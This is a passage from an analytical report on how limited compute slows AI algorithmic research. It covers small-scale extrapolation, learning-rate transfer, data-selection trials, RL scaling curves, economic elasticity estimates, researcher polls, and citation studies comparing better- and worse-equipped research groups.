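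Hoffmann and colleagues also extrapolated their correction from experiments much smaller than the model it was meant for. One of their three methods used runs of at most 3 × 10²¹ operations, about 1/190 of Chinchilla's budget, and its results closely matched those of the other two. The whole project still took far more compute than most entries in Barnett's catalogue.

### Extrapolating from very small models

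Many researchers have concluded that scaling laws based on models with fewer than 100 million parameters are unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to poor tuning rather than model size. They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable curve. Trying 64 produced a rough curve, and trying 256 produced an accurate one. Smaller models were more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

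They then tried the method on a dispute that had taken the field nearly three years to settle, over whether normalization layers belong before or after each block of a Transformer. They trained hundreds of models of each kind, with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. The whole comparison took only about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, because one such run takes as much as about 1,000 runs with 34 million parameters. Putting the layers before each block worked better across the sizes they tested, which matches current practice.

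Extrapolating much further would have been risky. When Lourie and colleagues estimated a separate minimum loss for each design, the curves predicted that the losing design would eventually win, but it stayed behind when they assumed a shared minimum. They found that predictions held up across about one order of magnitude, beyond which small sampling errors grew too large. A lab with few chips can therefore learn a lot from tiny models, but it needs hundreds of runs, and the results may not hold at the scale of a frontier model.

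Larger extrapolations have sometimes worked. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites developers who predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with 1,000 times less compute. It adds that only training a larger model can show whether such a prediction holds. A lab with ample compute can run these checks regularly, but a lab short of chips may not get its first real check until its final run.

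### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A good idea can also fail at large scale because settings chosen for a small model no longer suit a larger one. In an ordinary network, the best learning rate changes with width, the number of values that each layer handles at once. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives an example in which the best rate shifts by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Its remedy is muP (maximal update parametrization), a set of rules for scaling the initial weights and each layer's learning rate so that a training step changes the model's internal values by a similar amount at any width. With the Adam optimizer, for example, a model eight times as wide uses an eighth of the learning rate in its hidden layers.

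A team can then tune a narrow model and copy the settings to a wide one. A GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters beat its published results when trained with settings from a 40-million-parameter model. The tuning took only 7% as much compute as pre-training the larger model. This especially helps a lab with few chips, because each tuning run fits on a single GPU.

Later studies support muP within limits. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports that the best learning rate stayed the same from 0.24 billion to 8 billion parameters in models that used both MLA and Muon, though each run was short, at 1.3 billion tokens. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that with muP, a learning rate tuned at one width works at others, but longer runs still need a lower one. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that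 muP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language-model training, and that after this the learning rate transfers mainly because of weight decay.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared muP with a formula fitted to smaller runs. In their formula, doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the training text lowers it by about 22%. When they trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, the formula gave better models than muP at both sizes. But even the smaller runs used models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and about 120 billion tokens each, nearly three times as much text as Hugging Face's standard trial for SmolLM3.

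### How often small runs pick the right data

Teams have little theory to guide their choice of training data, so they depend heavily on small trials. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often such trials identify the better data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and used the results at 1 billion as the standard for judging the smaller models. Results at 150 million parameters, which took about 2% of the compute needed at 1 billion, correctly predicted the better of two collections about 80% of the time. Fitting scaling laws to several sizes was no more accurate for the same compute.

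A lab that made ten independent choices with 80% accuracy would get about two wrong on average, and all ten right only 11% of the time. In most of the errors, the wrong option would probably perform almost as well as the right one.

Accuracy also depends on what the lab wants to predict. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, tiny models predicted the results of larger ones well. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, predictions were little better than chance until the experiment was almost as large as the target run. Small models predicted better when Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the right answer, instead of only whether it chose that answer. On several benchmarks, including two coding tests, this raised prediction accuracy above 80% with 0.01% of the target's compute.

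The DataDecide team gave every model of a given size the same training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that each dataset has its own best settings, which a real lab would look for before its final run. In one of their tests, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of the same dataset. They also ranked 23 datasets using small models and again using larger models tuned for each dataset. When the small models trained at standard learning rates, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. It rose above 0.92 when they trained at much lower rates.

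That remedy needs no extra training runs, so any lab can use it, but Wang and colleagues completed more than 20,000 runs during the project in which they found it. Published research like this gives labs with few chips better tests than they could have developed alone.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, further reduced the compute needed for small tests. They measured how well a small model predicted each token of an expert's solution, rather than whether it could solve the problem itself. A model too weak to finish the problem may still predict the right next step. On DataDecide's 25 data collections, this method ranked the data as well as ordinary testing that used about 10,000 times as much compute. However, the rankings it was meant to predict came from models with fixed settings, so Wang's objection applies here too.

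None of these data studies goes beyond 1 billion parameters. DataDecide's largest runs took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations each, and DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took over 5,000 times as many. Lourie and colleagues exclude data choices from their method because models with equal loss can be expected to have equal abilities only if they trained on the same data.

### Reinforcement learning

Small tests are least reliable in reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of post-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how its results change with compute. They found that some methods that look better on a small budget are worse on a large one. They describe each method with a curve:

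score = R + (A − R) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed for half the improvement, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In an invented example, two methods start at zero and B is 1 for both. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 0.6 but takes 2,000 hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours the first method leads by 0.25 to 0.20, so a lab that stopped there would keep the wrong one. The two tie at 4,000 hours, and by 100,000 the second leads by 0.59 to 0.50.

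Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. But forecasting across a doubling of compute saves much less compute than forecasting across a thousandfold increase. The team also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fits less stable. Each ablation of the final recipe took 16,000 GPU-hours. By comparison, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours, on slower chips, for all the reinforcement learning behind its reasoning model R1-Zero.

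If other methods behave like this, a chip shortage harms reinforcement learning research more than model architecture research. That would also help explain why OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, did not immediately scale up its new post-training methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a sharper reversal. On grade-school math problems, SimPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, ranked last of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion. This evidence is weaker than Khatri's because part of the reversal came from how well the models formatted their answers, and the gaps between methods almost vanished on harder math problems at the smaller size. Li also did not run the reinforcement learning methods at 7 billion parameters. The roughly 240 runs took only about 235 GPU-hours in total,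 so even a university group could have caught this reversal by testing a somewhat larger model.

In late 2026, predictions for reinforcement learning were still reliable only in some cases. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers fitted curves to two training runs, then extended the runs to nearly twice the compute. The predictions held for math, which the models had trained on, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports reliable extrapolation across up to two orders of magnitude. The researchers achieved this by replacing the usual score, which rises unevenly, with a version of the Elo rating used in chess. If someone finds an equally smooth measure for language models, labs could make their reinforcement learning tests much smaller. For now, a lab short of chips has to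 run long tests or copy methods that a lab with more chips has already tried at scale.

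## Economic estimates of how much less compute slows research

If small tests predict large runs well, researchers can make up for some missing chips by designing experiments that need less compute. Economists study trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula that relates an output to its inputs. Here the output is the pace of algorithmic progress, and the inputs are experiment compute and researchers' work. Estimates of the slowdown for a lab with a tenth of the compute range from less than twofold to tenfold, depending on the formula and the numbers put into it.

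The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a lab short of chips can do much of the same work by relying more on its researchers' thinking. Below 1, they are complements. At 0, they have to be used in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers, so hiring researchers without adding compute achieves nothing.

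A standard formula with a constant elasticity σ is

R = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

where R is research effort, K is compute and L is researchers' work. At σ = 1 it becomes √(K × L). In this example K and L both equal 1 for a lab with ample chips, and the halves mean that the two inputs matter equally at that point. The table shows how many times slower research becomes when K falls and L stays at 1.

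| Elasticity | A tenth of the compute | A twentieth | No compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | Research stops |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 7.0 | Research stops |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | Research stops |

The 0.7 elasticity is an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing. People use it because they have nothing closer, though factories may be a poor guide to AI labs. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that, at roughly this elasticity, even unlimited research labor could make AI software progress only about six times as fast as today.

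### What four labs' hiring and computing suggest

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI labs directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated headcount, average wages, the rental price of a computing operation and research compute. They then measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

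With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. When wages doubled relative to the price of compute, labs used about six times as much compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu worried that their first version misses how experiments grow along with models. A test that was close to full scale in 2018 would be tiny today. Their second version therefore uses the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, measured as its research compute divided by the size of its training run. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and near-frontier experiments are strict complements.

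The two answers differ because compute got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. Suppose that over a few years a dollar comes to buy twice as many operations, while the largest training run grows tenfold. Compute is then half as expensive, but an experiment at the scale of the largest run costs five times as much. In the data, wages took a shrinking share of spending. If we treat the other input as compute, which was getting cheaper, labs appear to have replaced people with it. But if we treat it as experiments, and their price was rising faster than wages, labs appear to have kept paying for them because people could not replace them.

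Whitfill and Wu checked both versions in several ways:

| Data or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which overstates how consistent they are in the first version. One elasticity in that version is 0.89, which is below 1 and so makes compute and researchers mild complements rather than substitutes. The estimate from 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out complements either. The second version's estimates are near or below zero in every row, but for a reason that has little to do with experiments.

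### The one-third assumption

No lab publishes multi-year figures for its research compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore took the one-to-three ratio of research to training compute in OpenAI's reported 2024 spending and assumed it held at every lab in every year. They call this their coarsest variable.

Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent $9.40 on other R&D compute in 2024 for each dollar it spent on final training runs. That is 28 times the assumed ratio, and even MiniMax's ratio is about ten times the assumed one. The press reports probably counted a lot of experimental work as training.

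An error in the ratio affects the elasticity only if the true ratio changes. The calculation uses only changes over time within each company, so the elasticity would be the same if the true ratio was 9.4 in every year, or if each company had a different but constant ratio. The ratio probably did change, though. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose by more than half in 2025, while GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's.

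The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the second version most. It implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu point out in a footnote warning that the estimate could be badly wrong. The problem is more serious than the footnote suggests. The second version adjusts for the size of the training run, and since research compute is just that size divided by three, the adjustment removes research compute completely and leaves only headcount. The −0.10 means that, for a training run of a given size, labs employed about 1% more people when wages were 10% higher relative to compute. It contains no independent information about experiments, so it deserves very little weight as evidence that experiments and researchers are complements.

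The first version has a related weakness because it also calculates research compute as training compute divided by three. Labs made their training runs larger partly because compute got cheaper, but mainly because larger models worked better. The estimate of 2.58 depends on attributing all of that growth to prices. It also implies, as the first table shows, that a lab with no compute could still do research at about a third of the normal speed, which is implausible for a lab that trains language models.

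Either number is also hard to apply to labs short of chips, because the data include only one such lab, DeepSeek, and only for 2023 and 2024.

### What the second version would mean for a lab short of chips

The idea of counting near-frontier experiments may still be right even though it can't be tested with the data, but it has an odd implication for a lab with few chips. A lab with 10 units of research compute and a final training run of 1 unit can run ten of these experiments, as many as a lab with 100 units and a final run of 10. If the two labs' staffs are equal in size and skill, under the model they improve their algorithms at the same rate, despite the tenfold gap in compute.

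Now suppose the smaller lab matches the larger lab's run of 10 units and still has 10 units for research. It can run one near-frontier experiment instead of ten, so with an elasticity of zero, its research slows tenfold. A tenfold shortage therefore slows research either tenfold or not at all, depending on the size of the model the lab chooses to build.

The claim that chip shortages hurt labs mainly by limiting experiments is false in the first case, where the lab's only loss is a smaller final run, and clearly true in the second. Real labs are somewhere in between, and they face pressure to move toward the second case because customers compare their models with the leader's. Even if a lab loses no chips, it goes from ten near-frontier experiments to two when its research compute stays at 10 units and its final run grows from 1 unit to 5.

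The reassuring first case also assumes that a lab learns as much from an experiment near a small frontier as from one near a large frontier. That is doubtful for methods whose gains grow with scale, and the smaller lab may spend much of its effort rediscovering what the larger lab found two years earlier.

### Slowdowns from simple power laws

People who want a quick estimate usually leave out the elasticity and assume that, with the same researchers, the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to some power. An exponent of 1 means that halving compute halves the pace, and an exponent of 0 means that compute makes no difference. The table shows the factor by which research slows under each of the three exponents in use.

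| Exponent | Where it comes from | A fifth of the compute | A tenth | A twentieth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Payrolls of US research organizations | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.43 | Small polls, adjusted by forecasters | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.50 | One commenter's judgment | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 10 |

A slowdown of 2.7 means that a year's worth of progress takes 2.7 years. If a well-supplied lab made its algorithms three times as efficient each year, a lab with a tenth of the compute would make its own about 1.5 times as efficient. The last two columns matter because DeepSeek reportedly estimated its own compute at about a twentieth of the leading US companies', and Lin Junyang's range for the gap went up to a hundredfold.

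Only the 0.20 is based on measurement, and it was derived from how much research organizations pay their employees, not from how compute affects research. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), Douglas and Verstyuk tried to explain why computing power doubles about every two years while AI papers and patents double only every ten. They used the textbook result that, if managers combine workers and equipment sensibly and pay market rates, the exponent on equipment equals its share of the value that the organization produces. American research and development organizations pay about 80% of that value to their employees, which leaves 20% for equipment. With an exponent of 0.20, output doubles every ten years when computing power doubles every two.

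The model fits papers and patents well, considering that Douglas and Verstyuk did not choose the exponent to produce that fit. But it estimates compute for all of AI research by scaling total US investment in computers, and it does not describe any one lab's experiments. Their index of results on AI benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than papers did. They suspect that AI's share of all computing has risen, a change their series leaves out.

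AI labs also spend differently from ordinary research organizations. MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff. Excluding final training runs, compute made up roughly 70% of its combined spending on compute and staff. The same textbook reasoning gives an exponent of about 0.7, which would make a lab with a tenth of the compute five times slower, compared with 1.6 times slower at an exponent of 0.20. Some of that compute went to synthetic data and unreleased models, so 0.7 may be too high for experiments alone, but 0.20 looks far too low for an AI lab.

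### Asking researchers

The 0.43 goes back to *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. *Takeoff Forecast* used two informal polls. In the first, 185 people on Twitter said how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute, and the median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times. In the second, six AI safety researchers on Slack estimated their speed with ten times the compute and with a tenth of it. The median was 1.18 times the current speed with more compute and 0.6 times with less. Answers for the reduction ranged from 0.2 times the current speed to no slowdown.

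Kokotajlo and Lifland "speculate" that researchers at leading labs depend on compute more than these respondents do, so they lower 0.6 to 0.4. They then extend the estimate to a thirtieth of the compute and get 22% of the current speed, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.43.

The adjustment accounts for about half of the exponent. Without it, research at 0.6 times the original speed with a tenth of the compute gives an exponent of 0.22, almost the same as the figure from payrolls. The adjustment is reasonable, since safety researchers often work on small models, but it is a guess about people the poll did not reach.

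The answers also don't fit a power law. The Slack group expected to gain 18% from ten times the compute and to lose 40% from a tenth, but a power law that gives a 40% loss would give a 67% gain. This pattern would be expected if compute and researchers are complements, because extra chips would soon run into a shortage of people, while each further cut in chips would do more damage. If so, a single exponent will understate the damage from very large cuts. However, six people's answers on Slack can't establish this, and none of the six had actually had their chips taken away.

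Kokotajlo and Lifland cite another survey with a similar result. Five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. They expected this roughly 900-fold increase in research work to speed up overall AI progress by only 1.5 to 20 times, with an average of about 5. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named compute for large experiments as a possible bottleneck, but were uncertain how far many small experiments could replace large ones.

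Kokotajlo and Lifland also have the best survey evidence on talent. They asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people rather than at the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments. At an exponent of 0.43, that factor of 3.25 means a small team of top researchers could keep pace with an average team that had about 15 times the compute. But no large lab consists only of its best people, and a leading lab's staff is better than average.

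The exponent of 0.50 comes from a LessWrong commenter who guessed that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. The guess rests on a working assumption that progress scales with the square root of compute. The commenter checked this assumption against the AI 2027 surveys, so the 0.43 and the 0.50 are less independent than they look. The commenter was responding to a post by Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, who had argued that export controls will slow the discovery of major breakthroughs because the most valuable algorithmic advances need large amounts of compute to find and confirm. The commenter disputed much of this, noting that the experiments that first showed the value of the Transformer and two other important designs would take about an hour on one H100, but agreed that controls would substantially slow research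 if they really reduced compute.

### Lost experiments against a smaller final run

A compute shortage holds a lab back mainly by limiting experiments if these slowdowns are larger than the loss from training a smaller AI model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a model in which the two are easy to compare.

Their measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. It depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve at the rate

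dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ plays the same role as the exponents in the previous table. The β stands for ideas getting harder to find: the further a lab has come, the more compute its next proportional improvement takes.

Because of this last feature, a one-time drop in compute slows a lab's research only temporarily. Suppose a lab's compute drops to a tenth and then grows as fast as its rival's. At first its research is slower by a factor of 10^λ. As it falls behind, it works on easier problems that its rival has already passed, so its pace recovers. Eventually it improves as fast as the rival but stays a fixed distance behind. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that such adjustments take months, because compute is growing so quickly. If the lab's compute growth slows instead, its progress slows permanently. Halving the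 growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

In this model, Chinese labs would lag by a fixed amount if export controls left them with a constant fraction of American compute, but the gap would keep widening if that fraction shrank.

The size of the fixed gap in algorithms depends on λ ÷ β. If that ratio is above 1, a proportional cut in all compute does more damage through lost experiments than through the smaller final run, and if it is below 1, the cut does less. A later paper that uses Whitfill and colleagues' result reports that they attribute about 46% of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more training compute. Since Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment and training compute grew at similar rates, the ratio is 0.46 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.85.

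At that ratio, a permanent tenfold cut leaves a lab with a final run one-tenth the size and algorithms about one-seventh as efficient. The efficiency loss equals about a year and a half of progress at the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, 3.5 times per year. The two losses are too close for the data to show which is larger. The later paper gives a range of 31 to 71% for the 46% figure, which would put the ratio between 0.45 and 2.4.

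The model also assumes that better algorithms come entirely from experiment compute. The stated reasons are that this is plausible and keeps the formula simple. An appendix adds researchers' work as a second input. If researchers account for half of the improvement, the ratio falls to about 0.43, and a lab with a tenth of the compute but a full staff has algorithms a little over a third as efficient. The lab then clearly loses more from its smaller final run than from its less efficient algorithms. A lab that copies other people's methods loses even less from having less compute for research.

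Historical data do little to show how much of the progress came from researchers and how much from compute, because both grew together. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, headcounts at leading labs rose about two to three times a year, while the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3 times. A model in which researchers produced all the progress would fit the same straight-line trends. Whitfill and colleagues also ran an experimental test, comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and found that the time horizon rises steadily with training compute. This result supports the part of the model about final training runs but doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't test the part about experiments.

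OpenAI's own projected spending implies that compute growth will slow after about 2028. In the model, this slowdown pushes back the arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. Both dates assume that time horizons double every seven months, the long-run trend, but since 2023 they have doubled about every 131 days.

### When AI agents do the research

All these calculations assume that the amount of work researchers do stays fixed while compute falls. That was reasonable when people did all the work, but AI agents that write code, launch experiments and read the results also run on chips. In a lab that uses them, a compute shortage therefore reduces the work available to plan and analyze experiments as well as the compute to run them.

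The LessWrong commenter estimated the effect of the fivefold cut if AI has fully automated research. A lab with a fifth of the compute could then run a fifth of the experiments and a fifth as many agents, each as fast and clever as before. Losing agents slows research less than slowing them all down would, because agents working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The commenter therefore gave the number of agents an exponent of 0.25, half of the 0.5 for the speed of research work. Adding the 0.5 for experiments gives 0.75, so research would slow by a factor of 5^0.75, or about 3.3. The commenter rounded this up to 3.5, compared with about 2 when the researchers are human. With the same exponent, a tenfold cut would slow research 5.6 times and a twentyfold cut 9.5 times. These exponents, like the earlier 0.5, are judgments.

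AI agents can make experiment compute more valuable even when people still direct the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a company that normally gives its best team 20% of its compute. They guess that giving the team all of it would make the team only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. Once AI writes the code almost instantly, the next experiment is ready as soon as the last one ends, so five times the compute could make the team five times as fast. Chips rather than coding then limit the pace of research, so a lab with few chips gains less from faster coding.

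But agents can also save compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect superhuman AI coders to catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop hopeless runs early and look for smaller versions of each test. They guess that running smaller experiments would speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 2, and that reducing waste would speed it up by another factor of 1.2 to 2. These savings should appeal most to labs short of chips. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the same group explains that it has since become more cautious about how much AI will speed up research before AI can fully automate coding.

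Two papers from autumn 2026 look more closely at how agents use compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and colleagues separate the compute that runs experiments from the compute that runs AI researchers, and allow either to be a bottleneck. They looked for data on the share of labs' research spending that goes to compute for AI researchers and found none, so outsiders can't tell how much of what analysts count as R&D compute, or as serving compute, already goes to agents working on AI research.

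The other paper, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), assumes that compute is used only to run automated researchers. In its model, research consists of many complementary tasks, some done by AI and the rest by people. As AI learns to do more kinds of task, a fixed number of chips is spread across more of them, so each task gets less compute. Tadepalli states that the model leaves out shortages of experiment compute, so it isolates the second way a chip shortage can slow a lab.

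To illustrate how strong that effect could become, suppose one lab's agents can do ten times as much work as its human researchers, and a second lab has the same staff but a tenth of the chips. Under Tadepalli's formula, with the elasticity of 0.61 from the paper's main calculation, the second lab is only 1.2 times slower if AI can do a quarter of the tasks, because people are the bottleneck at both labs. If AI can do three-quarters of the tasks, the second lab is 4.5 times slower. Neither figure counts the experiments lost to the chip shortage.

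Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Tadepalli describes an effort to catalogue Anthropic's model research in 378 categories of task, weighted by the staff time each takes, but the published results give only overall shares, so they don't show whether AI leads the work that uses the most chips or mainly the coding around it.

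Both papers also address whether AI research could speed itself up without new chips, which would be the best outcome for a lab that can't buy them. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the figure at 9% since coding agents arrived, though it is rising. In Tadepalli's simulations, the condition for this self-acceleration is met in 49% of cases, and slow progress in getting more work out of each chip is the usual obstacle. Chinese labs have put a lot of effort into this kind of efficiency, with methods such as multi-head latent attention and Kimi Linear. But labs with more chips can adopt the published methods too, which would again let them run more agents.

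## Research output compared across companies and research groups

Economic estimates of how much a chip shortage slows research rest mostly on payroll data, polls and judgment. Another approach is to check whether research groups with more compute do more or better work, since groups already differ enormously in how much they have. Judging by published papers, they usually do, though the advantage for a typical paper is small. The leading AI companies are harder to compare because there are few of them, they publish little, and their research success helps them buy chips.

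### Papers and the GPUs behind them

For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues collected 6,517 papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Eight leading conferences accepted 5,889 of them between 2022 and 2024. The rest were submissions to one conference, ICLR, that were rejected or withdrawn. The team also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

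Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46, because a few projects used huge clusters. The number of papers did not consistently rise with GPU count. Hao and colleagues found a clearer positive relation with throughput (the combined speed of the chips), especially in industry. Citations rose modestly with GPU count and more strongly with throughput. Throughput is the better measure because four new data-center chips can do many times as much work as four old ones.

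These comparisons of averages give no single effect size and don't adjust for topic, team or institution. A famous university may have more chips, better students and more people reading its papers, and the comparisons can't separate the effects of these advantages. Hao and colleagues conclude that more GPUs do not inherently bring more impact, but that GPU power makes publication in top venues more likely. The ICLR data support the second conclusion only weakly, because rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar.

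The hardware figures are also incomplete, since only about 17% of the papers gave a number of GPUs. For 140 papers, the team could compare the published number with the first author's own answer, and 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Some of the extra GPUs probably ran experiments that the authors didn't report, a kind of work that Barnett's catalogue of innovations also misses.

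The median of four GPUs mostly reflects work other than pre-training. Only 13% of the papers were mainly about pre-training, and those used significantly more GPUs. Nearly half of all the papers were about inference, which usually means studying or using a model that somebody else has trained. Researchers can write thousands of such papers using a few GPUs each and still depend on a handful of companies for the models.

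Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, used much stronger controls. They searched 13,921 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at three leading natural language processing conferences for the type and number of GPUs. For each paper that gave both, they multiplied the number of chips in its largest setup by the chips' peak speed. Their citation results cover 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, which were old enough to have collected citations. They adjusted for conference, year, topic, team size and the number of organizations involved.

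| Outcome | Change with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|
| Citation rank within the same topic and year | 3.5 percentile points higher |
| Citation rank within the broader fields of the OpenAlex database | 1.3 points higher, not clearly different from zero |
| Expected number of citations | 61% more |
| Chance of being in the top 10% by citations | 3.8 percentage points higher |
| Chance of winning an award | 0.9 percentage points higher, not clearly different from zero |

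Adjusting for the authors' earlier citations and their institutions' standing lowered the first figure only slightly. An increase of 61% for ten times the hardware implies an exponent of about 0.21, almost the same as the 0.20 that Douglas and Verstyuk derived from payrolls, though the match is probably a coincidence. With a method that gives less weight to the most-cited papers, the increase is 19% and the exponent is about 0.07.

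Chen and colleagues stress that hardware explained only 0.4% of the variation in citation rank beyond what the other factors explained. But citations are so unpredictable that even a useful advantage in hardware would explain little of the variation. Their figures on concentration are better evidence of diminishing returns. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most hardware had 84 to 90% of the total hardware but only 27 to 32% of the citations.

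The effect of compute may be larger than these estimates. Chen and colleagues had no data on how long each project used its GPUs, so eight chips running for a day count the same as eight chips running for a year. Ranking papers within a topic also hides any benefit of being able to work on a topic that needs a lot of compute. If a shortage mainly reduces how many ideas a group can test, much of the loss will be papers that nobody wrote, which a study of citations per paper can't detect.

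### The same people at a company and a university

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that papers by all-industry teams tend to attract more attention than academic ones. In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) found that papers at top AI conferences received an average of 115 citations when a company was involved, compared with 38 for other papers. To see how much of this gap came from the companies themselves, Yue studied 3,965 researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time.

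The same researcher's papers received 12 to 44% more citations when a company was involved, depending on the estimation method. Most of the threefold gap therefore reflects which researchers companies hire. The rest could come from compute, but companies also provide data, engineers and colleagues. The benefit was largest for highly cited work, with a company's involvement making a paper 54% more likely to reach the top 5% by citations.

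Yue describes a case in which a company's resources mattered a great deal. By 2006, researchers at Cornell had developed model distillation, an early form of the method that labs now use to train on another model's outputs. Nearly a decade later, Geoffrey Hinton and collaborators at Google extended it to neural networks and used the company's data and computers to show that it worked at scale. They probably needed those resources to make the demonstration convincing, although the Cornell researchers had developed the original idea without them. The first conference they sent their paper to turned it down, but it had more than 14,000 citations by May 2023.

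Citations also measure attention more than usefulness. *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, an analysis on a University of Hong Kong blog, found that an industry paper had a 19.3% chance of being in the top tenth by citations, compared with 9.4% for an academic paper. But academic papers were more likely to be in the top tenth on an index of disruption, at 10.3% compared with 7.8% for industry papers. The index is high when later papers cite a work without citing the research it built on. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies were both more influential and more insular. If a well-known company's papers get cited partly because of its name, citation studies overstate what its chips contribute.

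### What researchers said in 2022

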